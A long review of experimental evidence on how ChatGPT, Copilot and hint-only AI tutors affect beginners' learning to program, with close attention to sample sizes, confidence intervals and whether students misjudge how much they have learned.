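| Kazemitabaar and colleagues | 33 and 36 | 0.7 | 53% |
| A hypothetical experiment | 63 and 63 | 0.5 | 80% |

If ChatGPT lowered students' scores by half a standard deviation, an experiment the size of Mahmoud's would fail to detect it about four times out of five. The Codex experiment, the largest of these, would miss it nearly half the time. Detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations reliably would take about 392 people in each group. These calculations don't apply to Gardella's experiment, because every student worked under both conditions, but its wide confidence interval means that it too could have missed a real effect.

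"No significant difference" in samples like these is therefore consistent with no effect, but usually also with a good deal of harm. The confidence interval is more informative than the p-value. On the next-day writing test in the Codex experiment, the averages were 61.3% and 62.9%, but individual scores varied so widely that the true difference could plausibly have been anywhere from about 17 points worse with Codex to 13 points better. A week later, the range was from about 7 points worse to 25 points better. That second result is fairly reassuring, at least for a course that makes learners modify every program, because it leaves room for a small loss but not a large one.

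Small experiments can also exaggerate effects. The 23-point advantage for learners in the top half on the Scratch test came from 34 people. In groups that small, a difference has to reach about d = 0.7 to be statistically significant, so any significant effect will look large, whatever its true size. Kazemitabaar and colleagues also compared the two halves on a dozen or so measures. Learners who already understand loops may plausibly get more from generated code, but we can't tell from this subgroup how much more.

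The same caution applies to experiments that found harm. Shen and Tamkin's quiz gap of 0.74 and Bergh and Vassar's recall gaps of about 0.7 and 0.8 were all close to the smallest effects their samples could reliably detect, so the true effects may well be smaller. These results are still better evidence than a null result from 19 people.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports a larger experiment, outside programming, that found a benefit. In it, 211 American undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay about it. A random half of the lab sessions allowed AI, and about 70% of the students in those sessions used it. A week later everyone wrote another essay on the same topic without AI. Students from the AI sessions scored 0.24 standard deviations higher on essay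 quality and 0.21 higher on a knowledge test.

This is a good reason to doubt that AI always weakens later unaided work. But the result may not carry over to beginners learning to program. The students in the study could already write essays and had to learn the subject matter, which a chatbot can explain. On average, they spent a bit less of their time writing and a bit more reading and searching. Beginners in programming need to learn to write code, so the same shift would give them less practice. The few students who had AI write the essay for them had lost their advantage a week later.

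Even 211 people is a modest sample for detecting effects of this size. By the formula, a study that split them evenly into two groups would reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or more.

### Experiments in real courses

*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten studies, with 1,069 programming students in total, that compared exam scores after learning with and without AI. Where students could use AI in the exam, those who had learned with it did much better (average effect 0.76, 95% confidence interval 0.24 to 1.28). Where they couldn't, the average effect of having learned with AI was close to zero (−0.06, 95% confidence interval −0.36 to 0.24).

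The pooled result makes a large average loss of skill unlikely, but an average near zero could combine courses in which AI helped with others in which it did real damage. Results differed between studies by much more than chance would explain. Across all ten, the true effects seem to have varied with a standard deviation of about 0.5, and whether the exam allowed AI explained less than half of that variance.

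Maier and colleagues also combined all kinds of exam, so their −0.06 effect reflects both writing code and understanding it. The studies often didn't check who used AI. Over a course lasting months, students in the group without AI can use ChatGPT at home, and students in the AI group can ignore it. Both make the groups more alike, which pushes the measured effect towards zero.

Most of the ten studies lasted less than ten weeks. Only two of the longer ones, Kosar and colleagues' 2024 study of a C++ course and Suh and colleagues' 2025 study of a Python course, had unaided exams. Both assigned students at random. Maier and colleagues judged the C++ study to be at high risk of bias and had some concerns about the Python one. They found no sign that longer studies gave different results from shorter ones, but with so few long studies, a difference would have been hard to detect.

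There is even less evidence on what students remember after a course ends. *It's Complicated* (2026), a study of automated feedback in a programming course, cites a review of AI tools in computing education. Most of the projects in that review lasted a single semester and left it uncertain whether students later retained what they had learned or could apply it elsewhere.

Instructors can properly test whether students can write code alone within a course. Rojas-Galeano et al. (2025), in *Between Tool and Trouble*, had students build a Java program with AI and then, a week later, extend it alone in 30 minutes on computers with no internet connection. The study mainly examined students' attitudes, but any instructor could set and mark the same task. It requires little preparation because each student already has a program to extend.

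*Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026) describes a more ambitious trial in a compulsory introductory course at a large North American university. In the eighth week, the researchers randomly assigned students to one of four lessons on using AI for learning. About six weeks later, students answered a follow-up question on paper, without AI, in the supervised final exam. A study of lost skill would need this random assignment, delay and supervised test, but it would also need a group that went without chatbots. This trial had no such group and compared only ways of teaching students to use them.

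## Handing over the exercise, asking for explanations, and tutors that withhold the answer

Most of the experiments in the previous section compared people who had a model with people who didn't, so each average mixes the effect of having the model do the exercise with the effect of asking it for explanations. These effects on learning may be opposite, because students who hand over an exercise miss the practice, while a good explanation can keep a student working who would otherwise have given up.

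### Copied homework and later grades

Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting (2024), in *AI Meets the Classroom*, tried to separate the two uses in three studies of people learning Python. For one study, they collected the homework of 113 students in two graduate courses at a Dutch university in spring 2023. The courses set 55 and 65 short coding questions over four or five weeks. Students could resubmit as often as they liked and saw their grade each time.

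Lehmann and colleagues had no record of which students used ChatGPT, so they estimated use by having the version available at the time answer every question 50 times. They measured how closely each student's final code matched the nearest of the 50 answers, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). The average was 0.42. A short exercise has few sensible solutions, so a student who works alone can still write code similar to ChatGPT's. The measure also misses students who only asked for an explanation, so the study covers only the use of ChatGPT as a substitute for the student's own work.

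The researchers then compared each student's grades across questions, adjusting for each question's difficulty and how closely the code matched a classmate's. Grades ran from 0 to 1. Compared with code that had nothing in common with ChatGPT's, identical code was associated with a grade 0.18 higher on that question and 0.02 lower on each later question.

Students may turn to ChatGPT when they start to struggle, and their later grades would then fall even if ChatGPT did no harm. Lehmann and colleagues dealt with this by using ChatGPT's outages, which stop students copying for reasons unrelated to their ability. If students working during outages did better afterwards, the likely reason is that they had copied less. By this method, the loss from copying was 0.06 on each later question, with no detectable gain on the current one.

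The method is clever, but the estimated loss is hard to believe. A student who submitted ten ChatGPT answers in place of ten of average similarity would add 5.8 to their running total, which implies later grades about 0.35 lower, in courses where the average grade was 0.95. The same calculation using the estimate made without the outages gives a more plausible drop of 0.12. The outage records also cover only the time between a student's first and last submission to a question, so they miss students who lost access before submitting anything. And the later grades come from homework that students did with ChatGPT available, not from an unaided test. The study is decent evidence that copying did some harm, but its estimate of how much is unreliable.

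### Two laboratory experiments

Lehmann and colleagues also ran two experiments at a German university, with 107 and 69 students, nearly four-fifths of whom had never used Python. Participants had 45 minutes to work through 24 short lessons, each with an explanation, an example and an exercise. Some, chosen at random, could also chat with GPT-3.5, which could solve every exercise. Before and after the lessons, everyone took a 20-question code-writing test without a model, and they earned a euro for each correct answer on the later test.

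In the first experiment, software on the laboratory's computers accidentally blocked copy and paste. Three weeks later, the researchers repeated the experiment with pasting switched on.

| Average number solved | Exercises during practice (of 24) | Test before (of 20) | Test after (of 20) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasting blocked, no model | 15.1 | 3.1 | 7.9 | 4.8 |
| Pasting blocked, model | 16.3 | 3.6 | 9.0 | 5.4 |
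| Pasting allowed, no model | 14.3 | 2.6 | 6.8 | 4.2 |
| Pasting allowed, model | 18.0 | 3.7 | 8.8 | 5.0 |

People who had practised with the model improved slightly more in both experiments, but neither difference was significant. After adjustment for participants' backgrounds, the 95% confidence intervals run from about 1.0 question worse to 1.8 better with pasting blocked, and from about 0.8 worse to 2.7 better with pasting allowed. These results largely rule out a loss of more than a quarter of a standard deviation, which makes them more reassuring than most of the small experiments on writing code. But participants took the test straight after practice, when a half-remembered solution is most useful.

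Participants who had access to the model sent an average of 4.5 messages when they had to retype everything and 7.7 when they could paste. The share of messages asking for a solution rose from 42% to 64%, while the number asking for an explanation hardly changed. When pasting was allowed, 42% of the requests for a solution came before the person had attempted the exercise.

The extra delegation had surprisingly little effect on the final test. Model users who could paste completed 1.7 more exercises than those who couldn't and scored 0.25 questions lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.74). Lehmann and colleagues think that two effects cancelled out, because people covered more topics but understood each one less. To measure understanding, they compared people who had completed the same number of exercises. In that comparison, pasting lowered the test score by 1.4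 questions, each request for a solution lowered it by 0.3, and each request for an explanation raised it by 0.25.

This way of measuring understanding is biased against the model. Suppose two people complete 16 exercises each, but one has the model write six of them. The person who worked alone will probably do better on the test, because the other did only ten. But the model user wouldn't necessarily have learned more without the model, because they might have got stuck on the ninth exercise and never got past it.

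The plain test score avoids this problem. Each request for a solution was associated with a score 0.2 questions lower (p < 0.10), while requests for explanations were associated with no change. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that asking for explanations took time away from other exercises. The experiments therefore weakly support the idea that delegation does harm, and provide almost no evidence that explanations increase the total amount people learn.

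Having the model raised the final score by about 2.6 questions for participants who scored above the median on the first test, and made almost no difference for the rest (0.04). Lehmann and colleagues conclude that the model harms students with less prior knowledge, but that finding also relies on comparing people who completed equal numbers of exercises. The unadjusted scores follow the same pattern as those in the Codex experiment.

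### Students who choose their own kind of help

Jošt, Taneski and Karakatič (2024), in *The Impact of Large Language Models on Programming Education*, followed 32 second-year students at the University of Maribor in Slovenia for ten weeks while they learned React, a library for building web pages. For the first nine weeks, the students could use any model however they liked on four assignments. In the tenth week, they had two hours to build an application without a model, though they could use Google and React's documentation. Students who reported relying more on models to write or debug code had lower final grades. Using models for explanations was less strongly linked to grades.

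These results match the idea that delegation does harm and explanations mostly don't. But the same pattern would appear if struggling students delegated more. Jošt and colleagues also waited until students had received their grades to ask about their habits, in order to encourage honesty. A student with a poor grade may be more likely to remember relying on a model, or to blame it.

Other studies suggest that this problem is serious. In the first experiment by Lehmann and colleagues, the six people who had the model but never used it improved by 7.8 questions, compared with 5.4 for everyone who had it, presumably because they didn't need help. *It's Complicated* describes an online web development course in which a model attached hints to wrong submissions. Students who had received hints were less likely to solve later steps of the final project in the same part of the course. But these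 students also differed from the others on project steps they had begun before their first hint, so the hints can't be the whole explanation.

Randomized experiments have the same problem when researchers sort participants by what they did. Contractor and Reyes randomly assigned access to AI in their essay experiment. In the July 2026 version of their paper, students with access scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on an unaided knowledge test, both right after the session and a week later. They were also more likely to break the rules on the first test, which could account for about a third of the immediate gain. Contractor and Reyes then used a model to classify the AI users by their chat logs. Of these students, 49% had used AI to support their own work, for instance by asking it to explain a concept, and 32% had it do the work for them.

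| Gain from AI access, in standard deviations | Students who worked with AI | Students who had AI do the work |
|---|---|---|
| Essay quality, first session (AI allowed) | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Knowledge test, first session (unaided) | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Essay quality, a week later (unaided) | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Knowledge test, a week later (unaided) | 0.29 | 0.19 |

Contractor and Reyes call these patterns sharply different. That is fair for the essays written with AI, but a week later the differences were small, and none of the four gains was significant at the 5% level. The students who had AI do the work also spent 8% less time on the task than those who worked with it, so they may have cared less about learning the topic.

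Researchers have to assign students a kind of help to find out what effect it has. Amanlou, Amou-Jafari and colleagues (2026) came close to doing this in *Beyond Access*, which studied a four-week statistics course at the University of Tehran. They divided 50 students into three groups with similar early scores. One group practised without a model, another had a model, and the third had the same model plus training in how to use it. The training covered treating the model as a tutor that makes mistakes, asking about reasoning before answers, requesting one hint at a time, and checking its responses.

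The training changed habits only moderately, with trained students following 3.2 of the six rules on average and untrained students 2.4. Before comparing quiz scores, Amanlou and colleagues moved four students into the group whose chats theirs resembled, so the comparison is again partly between people who chose to behave differently. Students who followed the rules tended to do better on quizzes without help, but only 37 students remained in the analysis. The researchers call the result promising and ask for further tests, which seems right.

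### Tutors that give hints

A student can't get a finished program from a restricted tutor, however they ask. Researchers can also assign students to such a tutor at random, so comparisons between tutors don't depend on which students like asking for hints.

*The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education* (2026) reports a randomized trial that Patrick Bassner and colleagues ran at the Technical University of Munich, in which 275 students worked on a programming task. Some had Iris, a tutor that gives hints but holds back full solutions, while others had ChatGPT or only ordinary web resources.

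Both AI groups scored significantly higher on the exercise than the group without AI. On tests of conceptual knowledge and code comprehension, the three groups did about equally well. TUM's *Study Results* gives p = 0.136 for the difference in comprehension. Both AI groups reported less frustration, but only the Iris group became more motivated by the work itself.

Exercise scores bunched at the top of the scale for students using ChatGPT and at the bottom for students without AI, while scores for students using Iris covered the whole range. The TUM researchers take this as a sign that students using Iris still had to understand the material to do well. If so, an instructor can learn more about a student's understanding from an exercise done with Iris than from one done with ChatGPT. Balepur and colleagues found that coding agents hid differences between students in the same way ChatGPT did.

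In the trial, students who used ChatGPT, students who used Iris and students without AI all learned about the same amount. That doesn't support the warning, also in TUM's summary, that unrestricted AI sets a "comfort trap" and leads to less learning. The trial could have missed small differences, though, because with three groups of about 92 it could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. It also covered only one task, which is a short exposure.

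The type of test probably matters too. In Bergh and Vassar's experiment, 85% of students without AI accurately recalled a line of their own code right after the session, compared with 48% of those with ChatGPT. The Munich tests covered concepts and comprehension, which may depend less on having typed the program. Neither experiment tested whether students could write a new program alone.

Bassner's group had earlier run a smaller randomized study, in which 33 students used Iris, ChatGPT or no AI to learn the Burrows–Wheeler transform, a way of rearranging text so that it compresses better (TUM, 2025). The three groups performed similarly, though TUM mentions an "encouraging uptick" in the Iris group's learning scores. With about 11 students per group, the study could reliably detect only effects of about 1.2 standard deviations or more, so the uptick is very weak evidence that Iris helped.

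Tutors can also withhold the answer in different ways. Suppose a student's rainfall function doesn't skip negative readings. The tutor might hint that the student should check which readings the function adds to the total. Or it might give a failing test case, showing that the function returns 3.67 for the list [4, −1, 8, −999] when it should return 6.0. The test case leaves the student to do the whole diagnosis, including the part that the hint gives away.

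*A Classroom Study of LLM-generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming* (Heickal and Lan, 2026) compared hints with failing test cases in an introductory Python course. Students who submitted a faulty program got a hint, a failing test case or no AI feedback, chosen at random. The study covered 6,693 submissions by 215 students in 17 lab sessions. Hints were associated with higher completion rates and faster progress to a correct program. The effect of test cases depended on whether they were valid, which makes sense because a generated test with the wrong expected answer can send a student looking for a bug that isn't there.

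These are measures of how students perform with help. A failing test case may well teach more than a hint because it leaves the student more to do, even though students might finish fewer exercises with it. Testing students without help at the end of the course would show which kind of feedback taught them more.

Pankiewicz and Baker (2024), in *Navigating Compiler Errors with AI Assistance*, studied what happened when the help stopped. The participants were 97 beginners in a first-semester course in C#, a language related to Java, at a large Polish university. One group got hints written by GPT-4 when an error, such as a missing semicolon, stopped a program from running at all. These hints were available only in the first half of each of the 14 exercise modules, and the second half had harder exercises. The other group never got hints.

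While the hints were on, the results were mixed, and the group with hints made slightly more mistakes for several common errors. After the hints stopped, that group had a lower error rate than the other group for five of the six most common types. The exception was an error in converting one type of data to another, which takes more understanding to fix than a missing bracket. Over repeated attempts, students without hints got better at fixing it, while students who had received hints got worse.

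This is the most encouraging result for hints in programming, but the study has large gaps. Only 61 of the 97 students submitted anything, the exercises didn't count towards the grade, and Pankiewicz and Baker didn't test whether the differences in error rates could be due to chance. Avoiding syntax errors is also a small part of the skill of writing code. The hints didn't withhold much. One example told the student to add a missing semicolon at the end of the line and gave the general rule that C# statements end with one. So the experiment suggests that students can learn small rules when they are told both the answer and the reason for it.

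*It's Complicated* describes another classroom experiment with generated hints, whose results were more mixed. Students with hints did better on the tasks that offered them. On eight tasks without hints, fewer of their early submissions were correct, but this gap shrank as they resubmitted, and they solved the tasks faster.

A restricted tutor also has to be useful enough that students will use it. Lehmann and colleagues describe an experiment by Nie and colleagues that offered students in an online programming course a chatbot with safeguards against requests for solutions. Few students used it much, and offering it made students less likely to finish the course. Those who did use it scored higher on the final exam, but this may reflect which students chose to use it more than any effect of the chatbot.

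### Making students try first

A student can still avoid most of the thinking by asking for hint after hint. Some designers have therefore built tools that require the student to do something before getting help. The idea resembles the generation effect from memory research.

In *How Does LLM-powered Coding Assistance Shape Incidental Learning?*, Tran-Le, Thomas and colleagues (2026) built a tool of this kind called LeetCoach. Its instructions tell the model never to provide a full solution, even when pressed. The model should split the problem into steps, ask how the student would approach each one, and answer questions about Python syntax with small examples unrelated to the problem. In one sample exchange, a student's program works on one list but fails on another that contains a negative number. LeetCoach asks whether the program handles negative numbers properly and what happens at either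 end of the list.

They tried it on 19 students, nine of them beginners at algorithms. Each student had about ten minutes for each of three problems on the same topic and could use the chat only on the second. The beginners barely improved with the chat, achieving about 6% of the possible gain in the share of test cases passed. On the third problem, working alone, they did much better than on the first and nearly caught up with the advanced students.

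Tran-Le and colleagues call these gains substantial in the paper's summary but later report that they weren't statistically significant. The study also had no comparison group. Students who solve three problems on one topic should improve through practice alone, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from LeetCoach. The researchers acknowledge both the practice effect and the lack of randomization.

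Tran-Le and colleagues also review earlier designs. In lead-and-reveal, the tool hides a generated solution and has the learner work out each step before it shows the line. For the rainfall program, the learner might have to say what the loop should do with a reading before adding it to the total, and would see the check for −999 only after answering. In trace-and-predict, the learner steps through generated code and predicts the value of each variable. According to Tran-Le and colleagues, these designs improved transfer to similar tasks but required more mental effort.

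Lead-and-reveal is closer to writing a program than trace-and-predict is, because the learner has to think of the next step. Under Anderson's theory, it should build more skill at writing code, while trace-and-predict should mostly train students to read code. But with lead-and-reveal, students still don't have to fit the pieces into one loop, which Soloway found to be the hard part.

Blocking copy and paste is a much cruder way to discourage delegation. Lehmann and colleagues recommend it as a simple change to a chat window, and in their experiments it reduced requests for solutions but had no detectable effect on unaided scores. People who asked for fewer solutions didn't ask for more explanations, and they covered fewer topics.

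### Preventing harm or adding a gain

The strongest evidence for restrictions comes from school mathematics. Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave some Turkish high-school students an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot for practice, and others a version that gave teacher-designed hints and withheld solutions. Students with the ordinary chatbot solved more practice problems, but on a later exam without AI they scored 17% lower than students who had practised without it. Contractor and Reyes put this loss at 0.19 standard deviations. Students with the hint-giving chatbot did about as well on the exam as those who had practised without AI.

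In that experiment, the restrictions prevented a loss but produced no gain. Lehmann and colleagues point out that the hint-giving version also made fewer mistakes than the ordinary one, so some of the loss could have come from the ordinary version's wrong answers rather than its lack of restrictions.

Contractor and Reyes compared their own results with 22 estimates from 13 randomized experiments in various subjects, and found an average gain in learning of 0.18 standard deviations. Losses often came from experiments in which AI could do the practice for the learner, as in the Turkish classes. Gains often came from experiments that used AI as a coach. One such tutor, based on the course textbook, raised exam performance by 0.34 standard deviations. This pattern supports restrictions, but the experiments also differed in subject, age group and length, any of which could explain it.

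In the essay experiment, students given an unrestricted chatbot still learned more than those without one. But 57% of those with the chatbot asked it to explain concepts, and having it draft part of an essay doesn't stop a student from learning how gene editing works. The mathematics classes are the closer comparison for a programming course, because students in both learn a procedure by carrying it out.

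The programming studies differ a good deal in what they can show:

| Study | What the researchers assigned at random | Test without the model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lehmann and colleagues, homework | Nothing (they used outages instead) | None | Lower later grades after copying |
| Lehmann and colleagues, experiments | Access to a model | Writing code, same day | No significant difference |
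| Jošt and colleagues | Nothing | Building an application | Lower grades with more delegation |
| TUM, 275 students | Hints, ChatGPT or no AI | Concepts and comprehension | No significant difference |
| Heickal and Lan | Hints, test cases or no AI feedback | None | More exercises completed with hints |
| Pankiewicz and Baker | Two groups with similar starting scores | Later exercises with hints off | Fewer errors of five types out of six |
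| Tran-Le and colleagues | Nothing (no comparison group) | A third problem on the same topic | Improvement, not significant |

Only the Munich trial and Heickal and Lan's study clearly randomized the kind of help that programming students received, and neither tested whether students could then write a program alone. The Munich trial found no gain from the hint-giving tutor and no harm from ChatGPT. The case for withholding answers in programming courses therefore rests largely on the mathematics experiment and on the theory that people learn to write code by writing it. Both suggest that restrictions keep students from losing practice. There is little evidence that a restricted tutor makes beginners better programmers than ordinary practice does, and the best of it is about syntax, such as semicolons and brackets.

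Restrictions on the course's tutor also don't stop students from using other tools. Outside a supervised room, a student who wants a finished rainfall function can ask ChatGPT, so the restrictions mostly protect students who were willing to do the exercise anyway.

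## Why students misjudge how much they have learned

Whether students choose to stop delegating depends partly on whether they notice what they aren't learning, and there are good reasons to think many don't notice.

### How delegation can feel like learning

Suppose a student pastes the rainfall task into a language model, which returns a function in seconds. The student reads it and understands every line. The total starts at zero, the loop stops at −999, and the last line divides. People judge how well they know something partly by how easily it goes, and a finished solution is easy to follow, so the student may naturally conclude that they could have written it. But following it uses what Anderson would call rules for reading, so the student hasn't found out whether they have the rules for writing.

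A student who writes a program alone discovers gaps in their knowledge when they get stuck or the program gives a wrong answer. For example, a student who doesn't know how to make a loop stop at a marker may be unable to start, or may write a loop that reads past the marker, so that the program prints 4.25 instead of 4.0. A student who uses a model avoids these failures and so doesn't discover what they don't know. When the automatic checker then gives the program full marks, the student can mistake this for evidence that they have learned.

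*Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that learners overestimate their understanding when they practise with support that they won't have in the test. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of secondary-school students by Kreijkes and colleagues. Students who relied on AI-generated notes found comprehension tasks easier than students who wrote their own, but remembered less. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* points out that fluent output can be most persuasive to people who know too little to question it, so beginners may be especially easy to mislead.

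### Watching novices with Copilot

The best-known evidence from programming comes from a small, early study, *The Widening Gap* (Prather, Reeves and colleagues, 2024). In it, 21 students in a first C++ course had 35 minutes to write a program that reads numbers until it reaches a zero and reports whether more were positive or negative. Copilot made suggestions in the editor, and ChatGPT was open in a browser. The students thought aloud while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Their instructor had used both tools in class from the start and had often discussed the tools' mistakes.

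Twenty of the 21 students finished. Eleven had no serious trouble, and several of them quickly recognised and ignored bad AI suggestions. The other ten struggled, but nine still produced a working program. In an earlier study with the same task and time limit but no AI, 11 of 31 students failed, and all 11 knew they had failed.

One struggling student said they used ChatGPT "more like a personal tutor than an answer solver", and asked it for instructions without the full answer. ChatGPT gave six steps and a solution anyway. The student read the first step, scrolled down and copied the code, and later asked the researcher how a loop stops. Their program eventually passed every test. Another student skipped ChatGPT's explanation and looked straight at the code.

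Prather and colleagues concluded that most of the ten students finished with an "illusion of competence", thinking they understood more than they did. That is plausible, but it is the researchers' interpretation of what students said and did, since nobody took an unaided test afterwards or predicted how they would do on one. One of the ten did not share the illusion and said outright that they didn't understand code at all.

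Andleeb, Kantorski and Carver (2025), in *ChatGPT in Introductory Programming*, compared students' impressions of how much they had learned with their quiz results. The 27 first-year students had ChatGPT for one of two C assignments. Those who had it for the first assignment did no better on the quiz overall than those without it, while those who had it for the second did better. Yet students reported learning more with ChatGPT on the first. The study is very weak evidence, because different students rated each assignment and one table lists 14 correct answers to a single question from a group of 13.

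### Assisted work as a guide to unaided work

Students can misjudge how much they have learned even when they examine their own results carefully, if they got those results with help. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) measured this in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, using logic puzzles in which people put six objects in order from five clues. The 124 participants, all American graduates, worked alone for about eight minutes, then in one of three randomly assigned groups for 20 minutes, then alone again. In the middle phase, one group had no help. The other two could give up 0.1 or 0.18 of a point per request to see the correct position of one object, when a solved puzzle earned one point. The "AI" was a simulation that never made mistakes.

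Wu and colleagues predicted each person's speed at placing objects correctly in the last phase from their speed in the middle phase. The predictions overestimated people who had bought help by 0.22 correct objects a minute (their actual average was 3.42) and underestimated everyone else by 0.15. A student who expects to do as well in an exam as on assisted homework makes the same kind of overestimate.

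The effect on learning itself is less certain. From the first phase to the last, the group without help improved by 1.95 correct objects a minute, the group with expensive help by 1.66 and the group with cheap help by 1.32. That order fits the worry about delegation, but the difference between the no-help and cheap-help groups passed only a lenient test of significance (one-sided p < 0.10). In a statistical model, people improved more if they worked for a larger share of their time on each puzzle before asking for help, while the number of requests made no clear difference. People chose when to ask, so this doesn't prove that trying first caused the gains.

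### Giving up sooner

Misjudging one's ability matters more if it also affects how long one keeps trying. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three randomized experiments with 1,222 adults recruited online, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. About half the participants practised with GPT-5 in a sidebar. In the fraction experiments, the assistant already had the answer to each problem, so participants could get it by typing "answer?". The assistant was then removed without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem.

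| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, no AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

All these gaps were statistically significant except the difference in skipping in the second experiment. The first experiment exaggerates the harm because people had to solve at least three practice problems to stay in the analysis, which was easy with an assistant that could supply the answers. The researchers excluded 43 people from the group without AI and only six from the group with it, so more weak participants remained in the AI group. In the second experiment, they excluded people based on a test before practice, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to six (d = −0.20).

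In the second experiment, the 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, and those who had ignored the assistant solved 89%. The three groups had done about equally well beforehand on three easy problems. But people who ignored the assistant had practised much as the control group did, and the control group solved only 77%. The people who ignored it were probably better at fractions or more motivated to begin with, and the easy problems didn't reveal the difference. Similarly, those who asked for answers may have scored low because they were weaker at fractions or less motivated from the start.

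Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons for giving up. People who get used to answers in seconds may find ordinary work slow and tiring. They may also never discover what they can do, because they haven't struggled through a problem and succeeded. The experiments didn't test either explanation. A simpler one is that participants were annoyed at losing a useful tool without warning and had little reason to persist, since their pay didn't depend on getting the answers right. Students facing an exam have more reason to persist. The problems also came straight after practice, so the effect might have worn off within an hour.

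### Telling people what they handed over

If students hand work to AI partly because they don't see that they learn less that way, showing them should help. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues tested this in August 2026 with 704 British adults, who practised ten fraction problems and then did six new ones alone. One group practised without AI. The other four groups had an assistant that gave guidance by default and a full answer only on request.

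After each practice problem, two of these four groups received a short message that described how the person had used the assistant, explained what that meant for their practice, and gave them something to consider about their own understanding. A message might point out that the assistant had done the working, so the person had practised reading a solution and not producing one. The researchers instructed the model that wrote the messages never to recommend using the assistant less. Separately, two of the groups earned 10 points for a correct answer reached alone or with guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the full answer. The points had no cash value.

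| Group | Problems on which people asked for the full answer | Score on the unaided test |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | – | 65% |
| Assistant only | 18% | 62% |
| Assistant and messages | 13% | 67% |
| Assistant and points | 15% | 58% |
| Assistant, messages and points | 10% | 64% |

The messages reduced requests for full answers by about five percentage points and raised test scores by about five percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.1 to 10.7). The points did neither reliably, but they did reduce overall use of the assistant. People who received the messages scored roughly as well as those who had practised without AI, but the assistant alone had lowered scores by only three percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

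This experiment also has the most direct test of whether people overrate themselves, because participants predicted their scores before the final test. All five groups predicted too low. The group without an assistant expected about 3.0 correct answers out of six and got 3.9, while the group with only the assistant expected about 3.2 and got 3.7. The group with only the assistant therefore expected more and scored less, as the illusion would predict, but the difference was small and could be chance. Participants also saw the correct solution after every practice problem, feedback that a student who submits generated code doesn't get. And adults revising fractions are in a different position from beginners learning to program.

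The messages didn't make people's predictions more accurate. They may have worked by making people feel watched, or a little embarrassed to ask for the answer, and students might get used to either feeling within weeks.

Training may do more to improve students' self-judgement. Before a training session in *Improving Student-AI Interaction Through Pedagogical Prompting* (2025), computing students' confidence that they could use AI to learn didn't match their measured ability. Afterwards, the more confident students tended to be more able.

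### Does delegation feed itself?

Choudhuri and colleagues suggest that delegation may lead to more delegation, which they call a "cognitive debt cycle". In a programming course, the cycle might start when a student has a model write the first exercises on loops and misses the practice. The next exercise assumes that students can write loops, so doing it alone would take this student two hours, compared with 40 minutes for a classmate who did the first exercises. The model still takes seconds, so the student is more tempted to delegate than before, and the temptation grows with each exercise they skip.

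In one survey, 299 students in science, technology, engineering and mathematics at five North American universities rated statements about their use of AI and their habits of thought. Students one standard deviation higher on routine AI use scored 0.66 standard deviations lower on reflection, meaning noticing gaps in their own understanding. They also scored 0.41 lower on critical thinking and 0.21 lower on wanting to understand why things work. The pattern was similar for junior and senior students, and for those with more and less experience of AI. Students who were keen on technology and confident with computers also used AI more and reported less reflection.

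This survey can't establish a cycle because it recorded each student only once, and a cycle takes place over time. The researchers assumed in their statistical model that AI use affects habits, but students who care less about understanding may use AI more, which would produce similar correlations. The survey also didn't measure ability, which the cycle is supposed to erode. Choudhuri and colleagues acknowledge that they found only associations, and call for studies that follow students over time.

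An experiment in a real course could test the cycle. For four weeks, half the students, chosen at random, would use a chatbot that writes full solutions, and the rest would use one that gives only hints. All the students would then predict their mark on a supervised unaided test and take it. Afterwards, everyone would get the same unrestricted chatbot, and researchers would count how often each student had it do an exercise. If the cycle is real, the students who were given full solutions should score lower on the first test, have the chatbot do more exercises afterwards, and be further behind on a second test.

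That result would still not show whether the first half delegated more because they were weaker or because they had formed a habit. Researchers could test this by giving extra tutoring to a random selection of students from that half. If weakness leads students to delegate, the tutored students should delegate less than the rest. Reliably detecting even a medium-sized difference would require at least 63 students in each group.

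So far there is evidence for at most parts of the cycle. In the fractions experiment, people who had felt less confident at the start asked for full answers more often. After requesting one full answer, people who didn't receive the messages requested another on the next problem 70% of the time, compared with 56% for people who did. This suggests that asking for full answers can become a habit within minutes and that a message can interrupt it, but stable differences between people could also explain the repeated requests.

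### Students who notice

Some students do see the problem. In *New Kid in the Classroom*, Rojas-Galeano (2025) surveyed 20 students in Bogotá who had built a Java program with AI and extended it without AI a week later. Only three felt completely able to do the extension without AI, and three said that the AI's advanced code had left them dependent or confused. Writing a variant of the last exercise without AI may be the easiest way for students to check how much they have learned.

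Students can be cautious even without such a test. Bergh and Vassar's ChatGPT users considered less than half of their code their own, so they knew who had written it. A survey at one American university, *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Student Learning* (2026), found that students who used more AI tools felt better supported and relied on the tools more, but weren't more confident about working independently. One of Prather's stronger students said they tried not to use Copilot and liked to think problems through alone. Some of the student software teams cut back on AI after instructors pointed out how little the heaviest users understood of their code.

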